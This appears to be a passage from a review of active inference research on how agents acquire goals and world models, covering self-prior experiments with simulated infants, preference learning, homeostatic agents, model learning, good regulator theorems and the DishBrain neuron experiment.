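Kim and colleagues argue that an agent with a hand-written preference distribution C has not generated its own goal, even if it never receives a reward. A robot that keeps its battery at 50 per cent may measure the error itself, but somebody else chose that target. In their agent, C is replaced by a self-prior, a probability distribution that the agent learns from its own past sensations.

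Kim and colleagues allow for both kinds of preference in the expected free energy. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, the score is

G = −E[ln C(vital sensations)] − E[ln self-prior(other sensations)] − information gain

The first term covers sensations that the agent must keep within limits to survive, such as blood sugar. The second covers those that can vary harmlessly, such as touch on the arm. Kim and colleagues left the first term out of their experiments, so any preference among outcomes had to come from experience.

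Information gain fades as the agent learns, but the self-prior keeps influencing the agent's actions as long as its sensations differ from the usual ones.

### A sticker on the arm

In the simpler of the two experiments, the infant's right hand can be in one of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. The left arm lies under positions 1, 2 and 3 and has a touch sensor at each. With eight possible patterns of touch and five hand positions, there are 40 possible observations. At each step the hand moves left, moves right or stays, and the agent compares all 81 sequences of four moves. A sticker on the arm keeps the sensor beneath it switched on. If the hand is on the sticker, the agent feels a single touch.

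The agent knows from the start exactly what its moves do and how its sensations arise, so it has no information to gain. The score of each step is therefore only the surprise of the predicted observation under the self-prior, and curiosity cannot explain anything the agent does here.

At first, the self-prior gives all 40 observations the same probability, so each has a surprise of 3.69 nats. Every sequence of moves therefore gets the same score, and the agent moves at random whether or not it has a sticker on its arm. Kim and colleagues then had it make 10,000 random moves without a sticker. Only five of the 40 observations can occur without a sticker: a single touch under the hand at positions 1, 2 and 3, and no touch at positions 0 and 4. When they then put a sticker at position 1, the agent moved its hand from position 4 to the sticker, and when they moved the sticker to position 3, the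 agent moved its hand there too.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the agent starts as if it had made each observation once, and its hand then spends equal time in every position. The table gives the surprise per step in nats, including after a second period of learning.

| Experience so far | Sticker now at | Hand on sticker | Hand elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any position | 3.69 | 3.69 | 0 |
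| 10,000 steps without a sticker | 1 | 1.61 | 9.21 | 7.60 |
| The same, then 20,000 steps with a sticker at 3 | 3 | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| The same, then 20,000 steps with a sticker at 3 | 1 | 2.71 | 10.31 | 7.60 |

With a new sticker at position 1, four of the five hand positions produce an observation the agent has never had, either a touch where the hand is not or two touches at once. The agent can get back to a familiar observation, a single touch under the hand, only by putting its hand on the sticker. Moving from position 4 to the sticker and staying there scores 21.65 over four steps, and not moving scores 36.86. The softmax gives lower scores higher probability, so the first sequence is about four million times as probable as the second, even though it produces two unfamiliar double touches on the way.

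In the second period, Kim and colleagues left the sticker at position 3 while the agent made 20,000 more random moves. Afterwards the agent still reached for a sticker at position 1, but it moved at random when the sticker was at position 3. By then it had felt a touch at position 3 thousands of times with its hand elsewhere, so those observations were no longer surprising. By these counts, a slight pull of 0.41 nats remains, because the agent had also felt that touch when its hand was at position 3, before the sticker was put there. Kim and colleagues call this difference negligible.

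The agent had the same body and knowledge throughout, so only its history can explain the change. This is good evidence that an agent can acquire a preference from experience. It also avoids part of Sun and Firestone's complaint that the theory's expectations are inferred from the behaviour they are supposed to explain, because an experimenter can calculate the expectation from the record of past sensations and then predict whether the agent will reach.

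### A moving arm and a mirror

In the other experiment, the infant moves smoothly, bending its right shoulder and elbow and raising or lowering its hand over a left forearm covered by an 80 by 30 grid of touch sensors. It has to learn how its world works, which it does with neural networks. Another network learns the self-prior over combinations of touch and posture. The sticker comes off if the infant keeps its hand on it for ten steps in a row.

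After 2,000 training episodes, Kim and colleagues attached a sticker and ran 64 tests, with eight trained agents in eight test environments each. The agent reached for the sticker, kept touching it and eventually removed it. Expected free energy fell as the hand approached and was lowest once the sticker was gone. However, the agent had learned to reduce expected free energy, so this fall is weaker evidence than a count of successful removals would be. Kim and colleagues also chose to illustrate a run that showed the reaching clearly.

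The agent reached even when its hand began away from the arm. In that starting position it felt a single touch, just as it would with its hand on the arm and no sticker. The self-prior must therefore have linked touch to posture, because touch alone could not distinguish the two situations. Kim and colleagues compare this to a body schema, the sense of limb position that people use to guide movement.

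A follow-up, *Active Inference with a Self-Prior in the Mirror-Mark Task* (2026), describes a simulated infant with a sticker on its face that it can see only in a mirror. Psychologists give animals and children a similar test, and many take touching the mark as a sign of self-awareness. The infant could see and sense its posture, but had no sense of touch. Its self-prior had learned which sights normally go with which postures. Without any reward or instruction, the infant removed the sticker in about 70 per cent of cases, and its expected free energy fell significantly afterwards.

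The paper proposes that the infant uses the self-prior to tell self from non-self. A more modest reading is that the infant only needs to find the marked face unfamiliar and know which movements will make it look normal again. If so, passing the mirror test may require less self-awareness than psychologists have often assumed.

### Acting on a preference while learning it

In the experiment with five hand positions, the agent moved at random during both learning periods, so its preferences could not influence the experience it learned from. If it had been free to act during the 20,000 steps with the sticker at position 3, it would have kept its hand on the sticker nearly all the time and never got used to feeling the sticker with its hand elsewhere. On the same counts, the advantage of touching the sticker would have grown from 7.60 to about 10 nats. If the researchers had then removed the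 sticker, the agent would still have favoured position 3 by 2.40 nats per step because its hand had been there for so long.

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) had already studied agents that act on their preferences while learning them. In an earlier experiment, Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested an agent that sought information but had no preferred outcomes. It moved around a small frozen lake with a goal on one square and a hole on another, and it reached the goal half the time and fell into the hole the other half. It learned where the goal was from either result, so it had no reason to avoid the hole.

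In the 2021 study, the agents first learned a model of their world, and the researchers then stopped updating it. Over 50 episodes, each agent acted, added the states it had visited to a running count, and used the updated count as its preference distribution in the next episode. The score still included information gain. On a larger frozen lake with an unchanging map, the agents became more and more confident in their preferences and kept to a small area they had visited before, though it was no better than the rest of the lake.

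The agents explored most, taking the most varied paths, when the map changed every 20 steps during an episode, because they kept meeting states they had not seen before. When it changed at every step, they settled on two preferred locations and went straight to one of them, ignoring the changes.

Sajid and colleagues also let agents build preferences from the reward signal, which they treated as just another observation. Some of these agents came to prefer a special sub-goal square over an ordinary one. But ordinary squares covered most of the map, so agents generally saw those more often and came to prefer them. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls, the agents came to prefer looking at the walls. Those that started next to a wall stayed there, although the pattern of tiles kept changing and the agents still had a drive to seek information. A learned preference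 for common sights can therefore lead an agent back to something like a dark room, even though a drive for information may get it out of one.

### How much of the goal emerged?

The agent's reaching for stickers did emerge from experience, in the sense that Kim and colleagues neither told it to reach for them nor specified a preferred hand position. A fixed position would have failed as soon as the sticker moved. However, several of their choices turned a preference for the familiar into what looks like a sensible task.

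In the experiment with smooth movement, half of the training episodes included a sticker. If the self-prior had learned from all of them equally, having a sticker would have been about as familiar as not having one. The researchers instead selected its training data so that only about 5 per cent of the episodes had stickers, which made episodes without a sticker 19 times as common, a difference of 2.94 nats. This is a reasonable stand-in for a real infant's life, since infants rarely have stickers on their arms, but it means the researchers chose which part of the agent's history would count as normal. Kim and colleagues explain that they fixed the share because their method ignores the order of past experiences and so could not show a preference changing gradually.

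The design of the touch sensors also matters. In the version with five positions, reaching works because a hand on a sticker feels exactly like a hand on a bare arm. If the hand and sticker together produced a stronger signal that the agent had never felt before, all five hand positions would be equally unfamiliar under the same self-prior, and the agent would have no reason to move towards the sticker.

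The removal rule makes the behaviour harder to interpret. An agent whose only goal was to cover the sticker would hold its hand there, and the sticker would come off after ten steps. An agent that had learned about the rule and whose goal was a bare arm would do the same. Kim and colleagues take the continued contact as a sign of a lasting motivation to reduce the mismatch, which fits either goal. Researchers could separate the two by giving the agent another way to remove the sticker, such as a button away from the arm, which the agent would have a reason to press only if its goal was to remove the sticker.

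The self-prior also comes partly from outside the theory. The agent uses it to choose actions that minimise expected free energy, but learns it through a process separate from the one that minimises free energy. Kim and colleagues regard this separation as a limitation. They suggest that a higher level of the agent's model might learn the self-prior from long-term experience, or that it might belong to a separate memory system, like the brain's hippocampus. As with curiosity, a designer has to add this way of forming preferences, but without specifying which preferences the agent will form.

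### What such an agent can want

The self-prior gives an agent a reason to return to something familiar, and the agent may find a new way to do so. The simulated infant had never felt two touches at once, yet it passed through double touches to reach the sticker, though it could not have aimed for a double touch. In the version that counts observations, everything the agent has never observed gets the same low probability, so the agent cannot prefer one new outcome to another.

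A neural network is less strict, since it can assign a fairly high probability to a new sensation that resembles familiar ones. Kim and colleagues expect larger models to extend the behaviour from one shape of sticker to others, or from touch to sight. This would let an agent want something slightly new. It still wouldn't explain why someone who has always lived inland might long to see the sea, unless the person had built up an expectation of it from pictures and stories.

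Frequency is also a poor guide to how good something is. An agent that has had one excellent meal in 1,000 steps would find another like it very surprising (6.91 nats). Curiosity might lead the agent to try the meal, but the self-prior would then draw it back to its usual diet. A reward-maximising agent could learn from that one meal that it was worth having again, because it learns how good the meal was and not just how often it occurred, which is all the self-prior captures.

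The same mechanism can make an agent prefer a harmful state. Suppose an agent has been hungry for 900 of its last 1,000 steps and its self-prior includes hunger. Being hungry has a surprise of 0.11 nats and being fed has a surprise of 2.30, so the agent has a reason to stay hungry. Each further step without food strengthens this preference. Sajid and colleagues mention kleptomania as a human habit at odds with a person's objective goals, and suggest that learning preferences without reward can produce such behaviour. They also found that agents kept exploring if the researchers removed accumulated counts. Forgetting therefore protects an agent from getting stuck in a bad habit, but it would also weaken good habits.

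Kim and colleagues reinterpret an earlier study of premature babies in terms of the self-prior. The babies lay more calmly, with their limbs bent, when carers surrounded them with a soft boundary, perhaps because this resembled the womb they were used to. An inborn preference for being enclosed would have the same effect, so the study does not show that the babies had learned the preference. But it illustrates that returning to familiar surroundings can be good for an infant when those surroundings suited its needs.

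If an agent's past did not suit it, something other than familiarity has to move it towards a better state. In Kim and colleagues' full score, fixed preferences for vital sensations do this. For the hungry agent, a fixed preference that gives being fed a probability of 0.99 raises the total surprise of hunger to 4.71 nats, compared with 2.31 for being fed, so the agent eats. With a weaker preference of 0.8, the total is 1.71 for hunger and 2.53 for being fed, so the agent stays hungry out of habit. Kim and colleagues avoid this conflict by keeping vital sensations out of the self-prior. The designer then has to decide which sensations are vital and how strongly the agent should prefer them.

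### Goals from bodily needs

Several recent studies base these fixed preferences on the body's needs. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward when it brings a bodily quantity, such as its energy level, closer to a set point. Kim and colleagues classify this motivation as extrinsic because an experimenter chooses the set point. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that set points are not arbitrary, since the agent cannot stay viable without them. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) similarly describes living organisms as having needs and goals from the outset. The viability argument is convincing for an animal, which dies if its set points are badly wrong, but less so for a simulated agent, because a programmer also wrote the rule that makes starvation fatal.

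Bodily needs allow an agent's immediate goals to change without retraining. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a preference for keeping its levels of food, water and air close to full. It had to find food and water on a small grid, but could not breathe while on the water. Its bodily signals were unreliable, and it could make one more reliable only by making the others less so. When it did this for whichever need it believed was most urgent, it survived to the end of 41 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent when it treated all signals equally. Favouring the signal for the least urgent need did worse than treating them equally. An agent that prefers a healthy state may therefore still fail to survive if it cannot tell how far it is from one.

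In a later study, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), the agent's preferences changed with its needs. The more thirst it inferred, the more it preferred water, and the same was true of hunger and food. An agent with fixed preferences and equally reliable signals survived for 56 per cent of each episode on average. Changing the preferences raised this to 67 per cent, although the difference could have been due to chance. Sharpening the most urgent signal instead raised it to 83 per cent, and doing both raised it to 94 per cent. In a further test on 72 layouts, changing the preferences improved average survival, but not on the layouts the researchers had classed as difficult.

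The agents with changing preferences also kept further away from dangerous states, so they experienced fewer levels of need. Their learned model of the body was slightly more accurate than the baseline agent's for the levels they visited, but less accurate over the full range. Even a healthy preference can therefore limit what an agent learns. Adding a self-prior that included bodily sensations would have made the same narrow range of states more familiar and more strongly preferred. Here that would have helped keep the agents alive, because the familiar states were the safe ones.

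An agent needs more than familiarity to acquire goals that concern others. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reviews homeostatic agents that began to help a partner only when the designers made the partner's bodily deficit part of the agent's own drive. It also describes an agent that tries to keep many future actions open. This agent gave up some of its own freedom to let a simulated pet move about without being explicitly told to care for it, but only after the designers had included the pet's states among those the agent represented.

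## How do an agent's beliefs come to reflect the structure of its task?

An agent with a goal still needs to know which actions will achieve it. In 2015, *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* pointed out that existing work on active inference largely assumed an agent that had already learned its model, and showed how the agent could learn the model's parameters as well. The following year, *Active inference and learning* presented learning, perception and policy selection as different ways of minimising the same free energy.

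### Learning by counting

The agents in the 3×3 grid knew from the start which square they preferred, but they had to learn where each move led. For every square and action, an agent counted how often each square came next and divided each count by the total to get a probability. Every count started at a small positive number, so that no result began as impossible. Like the self-prior, these counts record how often things have happened, but they describe what actions do and include no preference among the results.

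Statisticians describe such a tally with a Dirichlet distribution. If the agent can see which square it is on, adding one to the count of whatever happened gives exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose an agent starts with a count of one for each of the nine squares. It then moves right from the top left corner many times and always arrives at the top middle square.

| Moves observed | Count for the true next square | Total count | Probability of the true square | Probability of each other square | Surprise on arriving (nats) |
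|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 6 | 14 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 51 | 59 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

For a move the agent has never tried, every square stays at 0.11, however well it knows the rest of the grid.

The size of the counts matters as well as their proportions. If the grid changed after 50 moves, so that moving right led somewhere else, the agent would need another 50 observations before it considered the new result as likely as the old one. Smaller starting counts make learning faster. With a starting count of 0.1 for each square, the agent would reach a probability of 0.86 after only five moves.

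When the agent is unsure what happened, it can divide a count between the possibilities. If it believes with probability 0.8 that it has reached the middle square and 0.2 that it has reached the one below, it adds 0.8 to the first count and 0.2 to the second.

### How actions shape the model

Nine squares with four actions each make 36 tallies. An agent that takes the same four-move route in every episode adds to only four of them. After 50 episodes, it gives the true next square a probability of 0.86 for each move on its route and 0.11 for the other 32 moves, an average of 0.19 over the whole grid. This is an extreme version of what happened to the agents with intermediate goals, which learned less about their grid than the unguided ones. The gaps in the model cause no surprise while the agent keeps to its route, but if something blocks the route, the agent does not know how to get round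 it.

Avoiding surprise can narrow an agent's experience even if the agent has no preferred outcome. In *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, Pae (2026) trained an agent to avoid prediction error in a grid with three zones, which differed only in how noisy the agent's observations were. By the end of training, the agent spent its time mainly in the least noisy zone, so it gathered little experience of the other two.

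A lopsided model can also be an advantage, because the agent doesn't have to learn things it will never need. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) tested this in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, using a simulated bacterium that seeks the source of a chemical. At each step the bacterium can run forward or tumble, which turns it to face a random direction. It senses only whether the chemical gets stronger or weaker in the direction it is facing, and it prefers "stronger". A good strategy is to run when facing up the gradient and tumble when facing down it. To discover this, the agent has to learn what each action leads to in each situation, which takes four tallies.

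Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. One agent minimised expected free energy, which combines preference and information gain. The others used preference alone, information gain alone, or random choice. They trained 300 models for each combination of method and training length. They then switched off learning, placed every agent 400 units from the source, and gave it 1,000 steps to get there. All the agents now chose their actions by expected free energy, so only their models differed.

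| Choice of actions during learning | Performance in the test | Accuracy of the whole model | Error in predicting the results of its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and information gain | Good after the least training | Lower | Second lowest |
| Preference only | Little better than with no training | Lowest | Lowest |
| Information gain only | Good, but after more training | High | Highest |
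| Random | Good, but after more training | High | Second highest |

The agents that combined preference and information gain performed best, although their model was clearly less accurate than those of the information seekers and the random agents. They had concentrated on what happens when the bacterium runs up the gradient, and learned more about this than the other agents did. When the researchers reversed the preference, so that the bacterium preferred the chemical to get weaker, the agents learned most about running down the gradient. The preference therefore influenced the agents' factual beliefs through the experiences it led them to seek.

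The researchers could also remove the most parameters from the same agents' models without making them account for the data less well. This suggests that a goal-directed agent can manage with a simpler model.

Some of this simplicity came from the designers, who gave the bacterium a model with only two states, rising and falling concentration, so it never had to learn that it could ignore its position or the location of the source. The model also had only four tallies to fill, so random actions covered them all quickly. In a larger environment, the information seekers did learn more accurate models than the random agents.

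### Early mistakes that last

The agents that learned by preference alone predicted the results of their own actions most accurately, but many could not find the source. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap", in which a poor model leads to poor actions, which produce only data that leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose the agent is facing up the gradient. Its first model assigns a probability of 0.3 that running will keep the chemical concentration rising, and 0.5 that tumbling will. In reality, running nearly always works. But an agent that acts only on its preference tumbles, and it ends up facing the right way about half the time, as it predicted. Because it never runs, it never corrects its false belief about running.

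After 4,000 steps of learning, 36 per cent of the agents trained on preference alone failed to move even 50 units closer to the source in the test. All the agents trained in the other three ways managed it. Extending the training to 10,000 steps did not help. One failed agent that the researchers examined tumbled continually because it believed that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing up the gradient.

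Tschantz and colleagues then gave one of these faulty models to an agent that also valued information. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps, and each tumble made the next one less informative. Eventually running, which it still knew little about, scored higher than tumbling. The agent ran, found that the chemical concentration kept rising, and from then on ran whenever it faced up the gradient. It never finished learning about tumbling, because running now satisfied its preference.

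Accurate predictions are therefore not enough for an agent to complete its task. The failed agents predicted their own experience well, and their preference would have taken them to the source if they had known what running did. The information term made the difference between success and failure, as it did in the control tasks where the goal was hard to find.

### Agents that do not know what they did

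To add to the right tally, the agent must know which action it took. Programmers usually give it a record of its actions. The brain's equivalent is called an efference copy, a copy of each command sent to the muscles. Neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain relies on one. In Friston's account of movement, the brain sends out predictions of posture and reflexes produce the movement, so there is no ordinary motor command to copy.

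Torresan and colleagues compared agents with and without a record of their own actions in *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025). An agent without one treats each possible sequence of actions as a hypothesis about the whole episode, including the part that has already happened. In the 3×3 grid, it considers 256 sequences of four moves. If it knows the grid well and finds that it has moved from the corner to the square on the right, only the 64 sequences that begin with "right" remain plausible. The next two moves reduce these to 16 and then to 4. The agent combines this evidence about the past with the expected free energy of the remaining moves. Early in training, though, its beliefs about what each move does are still random, so it can't reliably infer its past moves from its observations.

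The agents did surprisingly well despite this handicap. In a T-shaped maze with one correct sequence of three moves, all ten agents without a record reached the goal in every episode from the 36th onwards. The ten agents with a record did so from the 33rd, with a few lapses, and made slightly fewer mistakes overall. In the 3×3 grid, the two groups first reached a success rate of 100 per cent in episodes 38 and 37. Both later fell below 50 per cent in some episodes, and the agents without a record fell further. By the end of training, the two groups had learned almost identical beliefs about what each move did.

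In the T-maze, the free energy of completed episodes fell as the agents learned, but the expected free energy of their possible plans rose for the first 30 to 40 episodes, even though the agents choose plans that keep it low. At first an agent's predictions are so vague that most plans look less risky than they are, as the unfamiliar sequences did in the 3×3 grid. Expected free energy rises as the agent's beliefs improve and it learns how risky most plans are.

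The main drawback of working without a record is the computation it requires. An agent with a record revises one set of beliefs about the past, but an agent without one needs a separate set for every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows rapidly with the length of the episode. Torresan and colleagues conclude that these agents cannot yet handle larger tasks. The agents could also see exactly which square they were on, which made both mazes easier. If observations were unclear, an agent without a record would have to work out both where it was and what it had done from the same evidence.

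### Growing a model from nothing

The agents described so far started with a list of possible states and only had to learn how those states were connected. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that also has to discover the states. They tested it on a small arcade game they designed.

The game is played on a 12-by-9-pixel screen. A ball bounces around a box, and the agent moves a paddle left or right along the bottom to return it. Rows of targets fill the top of the screen. Hitting any target removes its whole row, but only the central targets give a reward. If the agent misses the ball, it receives a punishment and the ball returns to one of three random positions. Bombs occasionally appear just above the paddle and fall. A bomb that lands on the paddle brings a punishment unless the ball is there to protect it. The agent receives 111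 signals: the 108 pixels, the position of the paddle, reward and punishment. The game has 69,984 possible states and 258,552 possible transitions between them.

Learning began with 10,000 frames in which the paddle moved at random. The program measured how much information each signal carried about every other and sorted related signals into 19 groups. It then combined the groups at a higher level, where a single variable summarised what happened over two consecutive time steps. Each value of this variable can be thought of as a situation, such as the ball rising on the left while the paddle moves right. At this point the program had learned how the signals were related, but it had not yet stored any situations.

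It collected these in the second phase, from random games of 100 frames each. Friston and colleagues used only games that included at least one reward. After each game, the program did the following:

1. It added any new situations and the transitions between them.
2. It deleted every transition into a punished situation.
3. It traced up to 32 transitions backwards and forwards from each rewarded situation, and deleted any situation it did not reach.

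Suppose the program has recorded the ball leaving the paddle, hitting a central target and returning to the paddle. These situations form a closed path through a reward, so the program keeps them. It has also recorded the ball falling beside the paddle, which brought a punishment, so it removes that situation. In another game, the ball hit a target and then bounced off a wall just as the recording ended. The program keeps this last situation at first because it followed a reward, but will remove it in a final round of pruning dead ends unless a later game shows what comes next.

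The program can join pieces from different games. One game may show how to get from one reward to a certain situation, and another how to get from there to a second reward. The agent therefore doesn't need to see anyone play well. The second phase ended after about 170 games, when the model contained 64 rewarded situations that could all be reached from one another. By then the model held more than 2,000 situations, which pruning reduced to 986. Friston and colleagues estimate that expert play needs about 1,000 transitions, or 0.4 per cent of those the game allows.

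In the third phase, the agent controlled the paddle. It found the shortest path to the next reward by inductive planning, which works backwards from a goal and had solved the Tower of Hanoi problems. In each of 50 games of 200 frames, it earned the maximum 11 rewards without a loss. With further experience, it learned about 50 more situations and became more confident in its predictions. When Friston and colleagues merged situations that made no difference to the paddle, reward or punishment, about 700 remained and the agent still avoided every loss.

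Even an agent that played perfectly met some surprises. Its free energy rose briefly after it cleared the last row of targets, because the ball then restarted from a random position. Incomplete learning caused much larger surprises. When the researchers ended the second phase at 32 connected rewards instead of 64, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames, and each miss raised its free energy by 20 nats or more. It recovered but kept making occasional mistakes.

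### What reward and punishment do in this agent

Friston and colleagues argue that their agent tries to make its experience fit a model of rewarded behaviour, rather than to maximise reward. In that model, reward marks situations to return to, and punishment marks situations the agent should never be in. Reward and punishment also determine what goes into the model. The agent learns only from games with a reward, and it forgets situations that do not lead to or from a reward. The researchers compare this to learning to ride a bicycle without learning all the ways to fall off.

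This makes the model very compact but specific to one goal. The agents at the two doors stored their preferences separately from their knowledge, so they could respond at once when an experimenter changed those preferences. If the outer targets were rewarded instead of the central ones, the arcade player might already have deleted the transitions it needed. It would then have to relearn them, so it would probably do poorly in a devaluation test.

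The result is also limited because it comes from one small game, which the researchers built themselves, and they did not compare the agent with a reinforcement learning agent on it. The count of 170 games includes only games with a reward, so it does not show how much random play the agent would need if it had to wait for rewards. The researchers chose when to stop each phase, and they acknowledge that finding the right point takes trial and error. The agent cannot use what it learns about the ball on one side of the screen to predict how it will behave on the other, so it has to see every transition. The method depends on rewards that the agent can return to repeatedly, so Friston and colleagues doubt that it could learn chess, which ends at checkmate. Nine of the ten authors list an affiliation with VERSES.

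### The good regulator theorem

The bacterium and the arcade player succeeded with very incomplete models. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem about whether a successful agent needs a model at all. Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", where a regulator is anything that keeps the system's outcomes steady. This idea influenced both control theory and the free energy principle.

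Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves less than its title suggests. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it assumes that the regulator knows the full state of the system and that the links between states, responses and outcomes involve no chance. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, and the theorem applies only to the simplest of these. Suppose a cold room has two equally good heaters. A controller that tosses a coin to choose between them keeps the room just as warm as one that always uses the same heater, but the theorem excludes it as unnecessarily complex. The remaining controllers have one fixed response to each state of the room, and Conant and Ashby count this set of responses as a model of the room.

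In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that this is a very weak sense of "model". A controller that responds the same way to every state also qualifies, although nobody could use it to predict anything.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem for agents that cannot see everything around them. They define a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C, and call an agent a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, the conditions stay acceptable forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it acts and receives signals.

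Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off when it receives a signal that the room has reached 21 °C, and on when it receives a signal that the room has fallen to 19 °C. Once this cycle is running, the heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and off only when it is at 20 or 21 °C. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs remain correct as the room warms. After one step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21 °C. If the signal for 21 °C arrives, the thermostat switches to "off", which includes 21 °C. If no signal arrives, the room must be at 20 °C, and the thermostat stays "on", which includes 20 °C. The new belief may be less precise than the evidence allows,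 but it always includes the actual temperature.

The theorem also applies to an agent that regulates itself, for example by keeping its body temperature within limits. Its beliefs are still about the environment.

But the model may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator because it keeps a door open. An observer can interpret its one internal state as an unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They conclude that their theorem gives no reason to design every regulator by first building a model. The theorem assumes that time passes in steps and that neither the agent nor the environment behaves randomly. The observer has to choose what counts as the agent and what counts as success.

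### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by requiring more of the agent. Their agent has to achieve many goals in the same environment. A goal may involve several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of steps is called its depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

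The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and does not choose at random. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch its choices can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

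√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a result that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 if the agent can handle goals of depth 10, 0.07 for depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a lever works 70 per cent of the time. The agent must pull it ten times and can aim either for more than r successes or for at most r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. It can't influence the lever, so it should choose whichever result is more likely. When r is 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect agent chooses that. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. From the point where it switches, we can infer that the lever works about seven times in ten. An agent without this information in some form would switch at the wrong point and fail too often.

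Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions, since each failed completely at some goals. The probabilities recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

An agent that pursues only immediate results is an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that always maximises its chance of reaching the right state on the next step, yet nothing useful about the probabilities can be learned from its choices. Knowledge of rare events may also be missing, because an imperfect agent can do well without it. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses its knowledge to plan.

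*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the proofs to agents that choose at random and environments that the agent cannot fully observe. An agent therefore cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising its choices, although its choices then reveal what it knows less precisely. For agents that randomise, δ must be less than one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough to recover the model, so the agent need not be so versatile.

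Richens and colleagues note that active inference assumes agents have models of the world, and they see their theorem as a justification for this assumption. The justification applies to agents with many goals. The bacterium and the arcade player each had one kind of goal, so the theorem doesn't require them to know most of what their actions could do. This fits the view in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that a model need only capture what matters for its purpose. If a surprise minimiser still succeeded nearly every time when an experimenter kept changing its preferences, it would need a much more complete model than the bacterium or the arcade player had.

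## Do living neurons pursue goals by avoiding unpredictable input?

A programmer can read a simulated agent's model and preferences, but an experimenter working with living neurons can only control the cells' input and observe their behaviour. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected cells from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to a version of the arcade game Pong. Whenever the cells missed the ball, they received unpredictable input. The researchers reported that the cells improved within minutes. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, the company that developed the system, and Friston co-wrote the paper.

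### The DishBrain experiment

The system, DishBrain, is a single layer of roughly a million cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. In this version of Pong, a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle up and down one wall to return it.

Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode showed where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached the paddle's wall. Software moved the paddle by comparing the cells' activity in two "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip. The paddle moved up when one region was more active and down when the other was. The software corrected for differences in the regions' usual activity but did not learn, so any learning had to take place in the cells.

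After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst of pulses for a tenth of a second, and play continued. After a miss, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds. Then, after a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to keep their input predictable, they should come to hit the ball, since this avoids the random pulses. Friston and colleagues add that nobody knows what a dish of neurons would find rewarding, but the free energy principle predicts what it should avoid. The setup resembles the unstable games in which SMiRL learned useful behaviour, because the input becomes disordered unless the agent acts well. However, the Tetris board fills up under the game's own rules, whereas the experimenters here chose to deliver random pulses after a miss and could have delivered them after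 a hit instead. Kagan and colleagues accordingly describe the goal as "externally defined".

### How much the cultures improved

The main experiment included 101 sessions with nine mouse cultures and 138 with eleven human ones. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining fifteen. They measured the average number of hits per rally, the number of "aces" (rallies in which the paddle missed the first ball) and the number of long rallies (those with more than three hits).

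Both kinds of culture improved on all three measures. The table shows the size of each improvement, calculated from the reported test statistics. The unit is the standard deviation of the change from session to session.

| Measure | Mouse cells | Human cells |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rallies | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Fewer aces | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| More long rallies | 0.55 | 0.88 |

These are moderate to large effects for average rally length, though the play remained poor by human standards. In their significance tests, the researchers counted every session as a separate observation. Sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble one another, so the results are less certain than the tests indicate.

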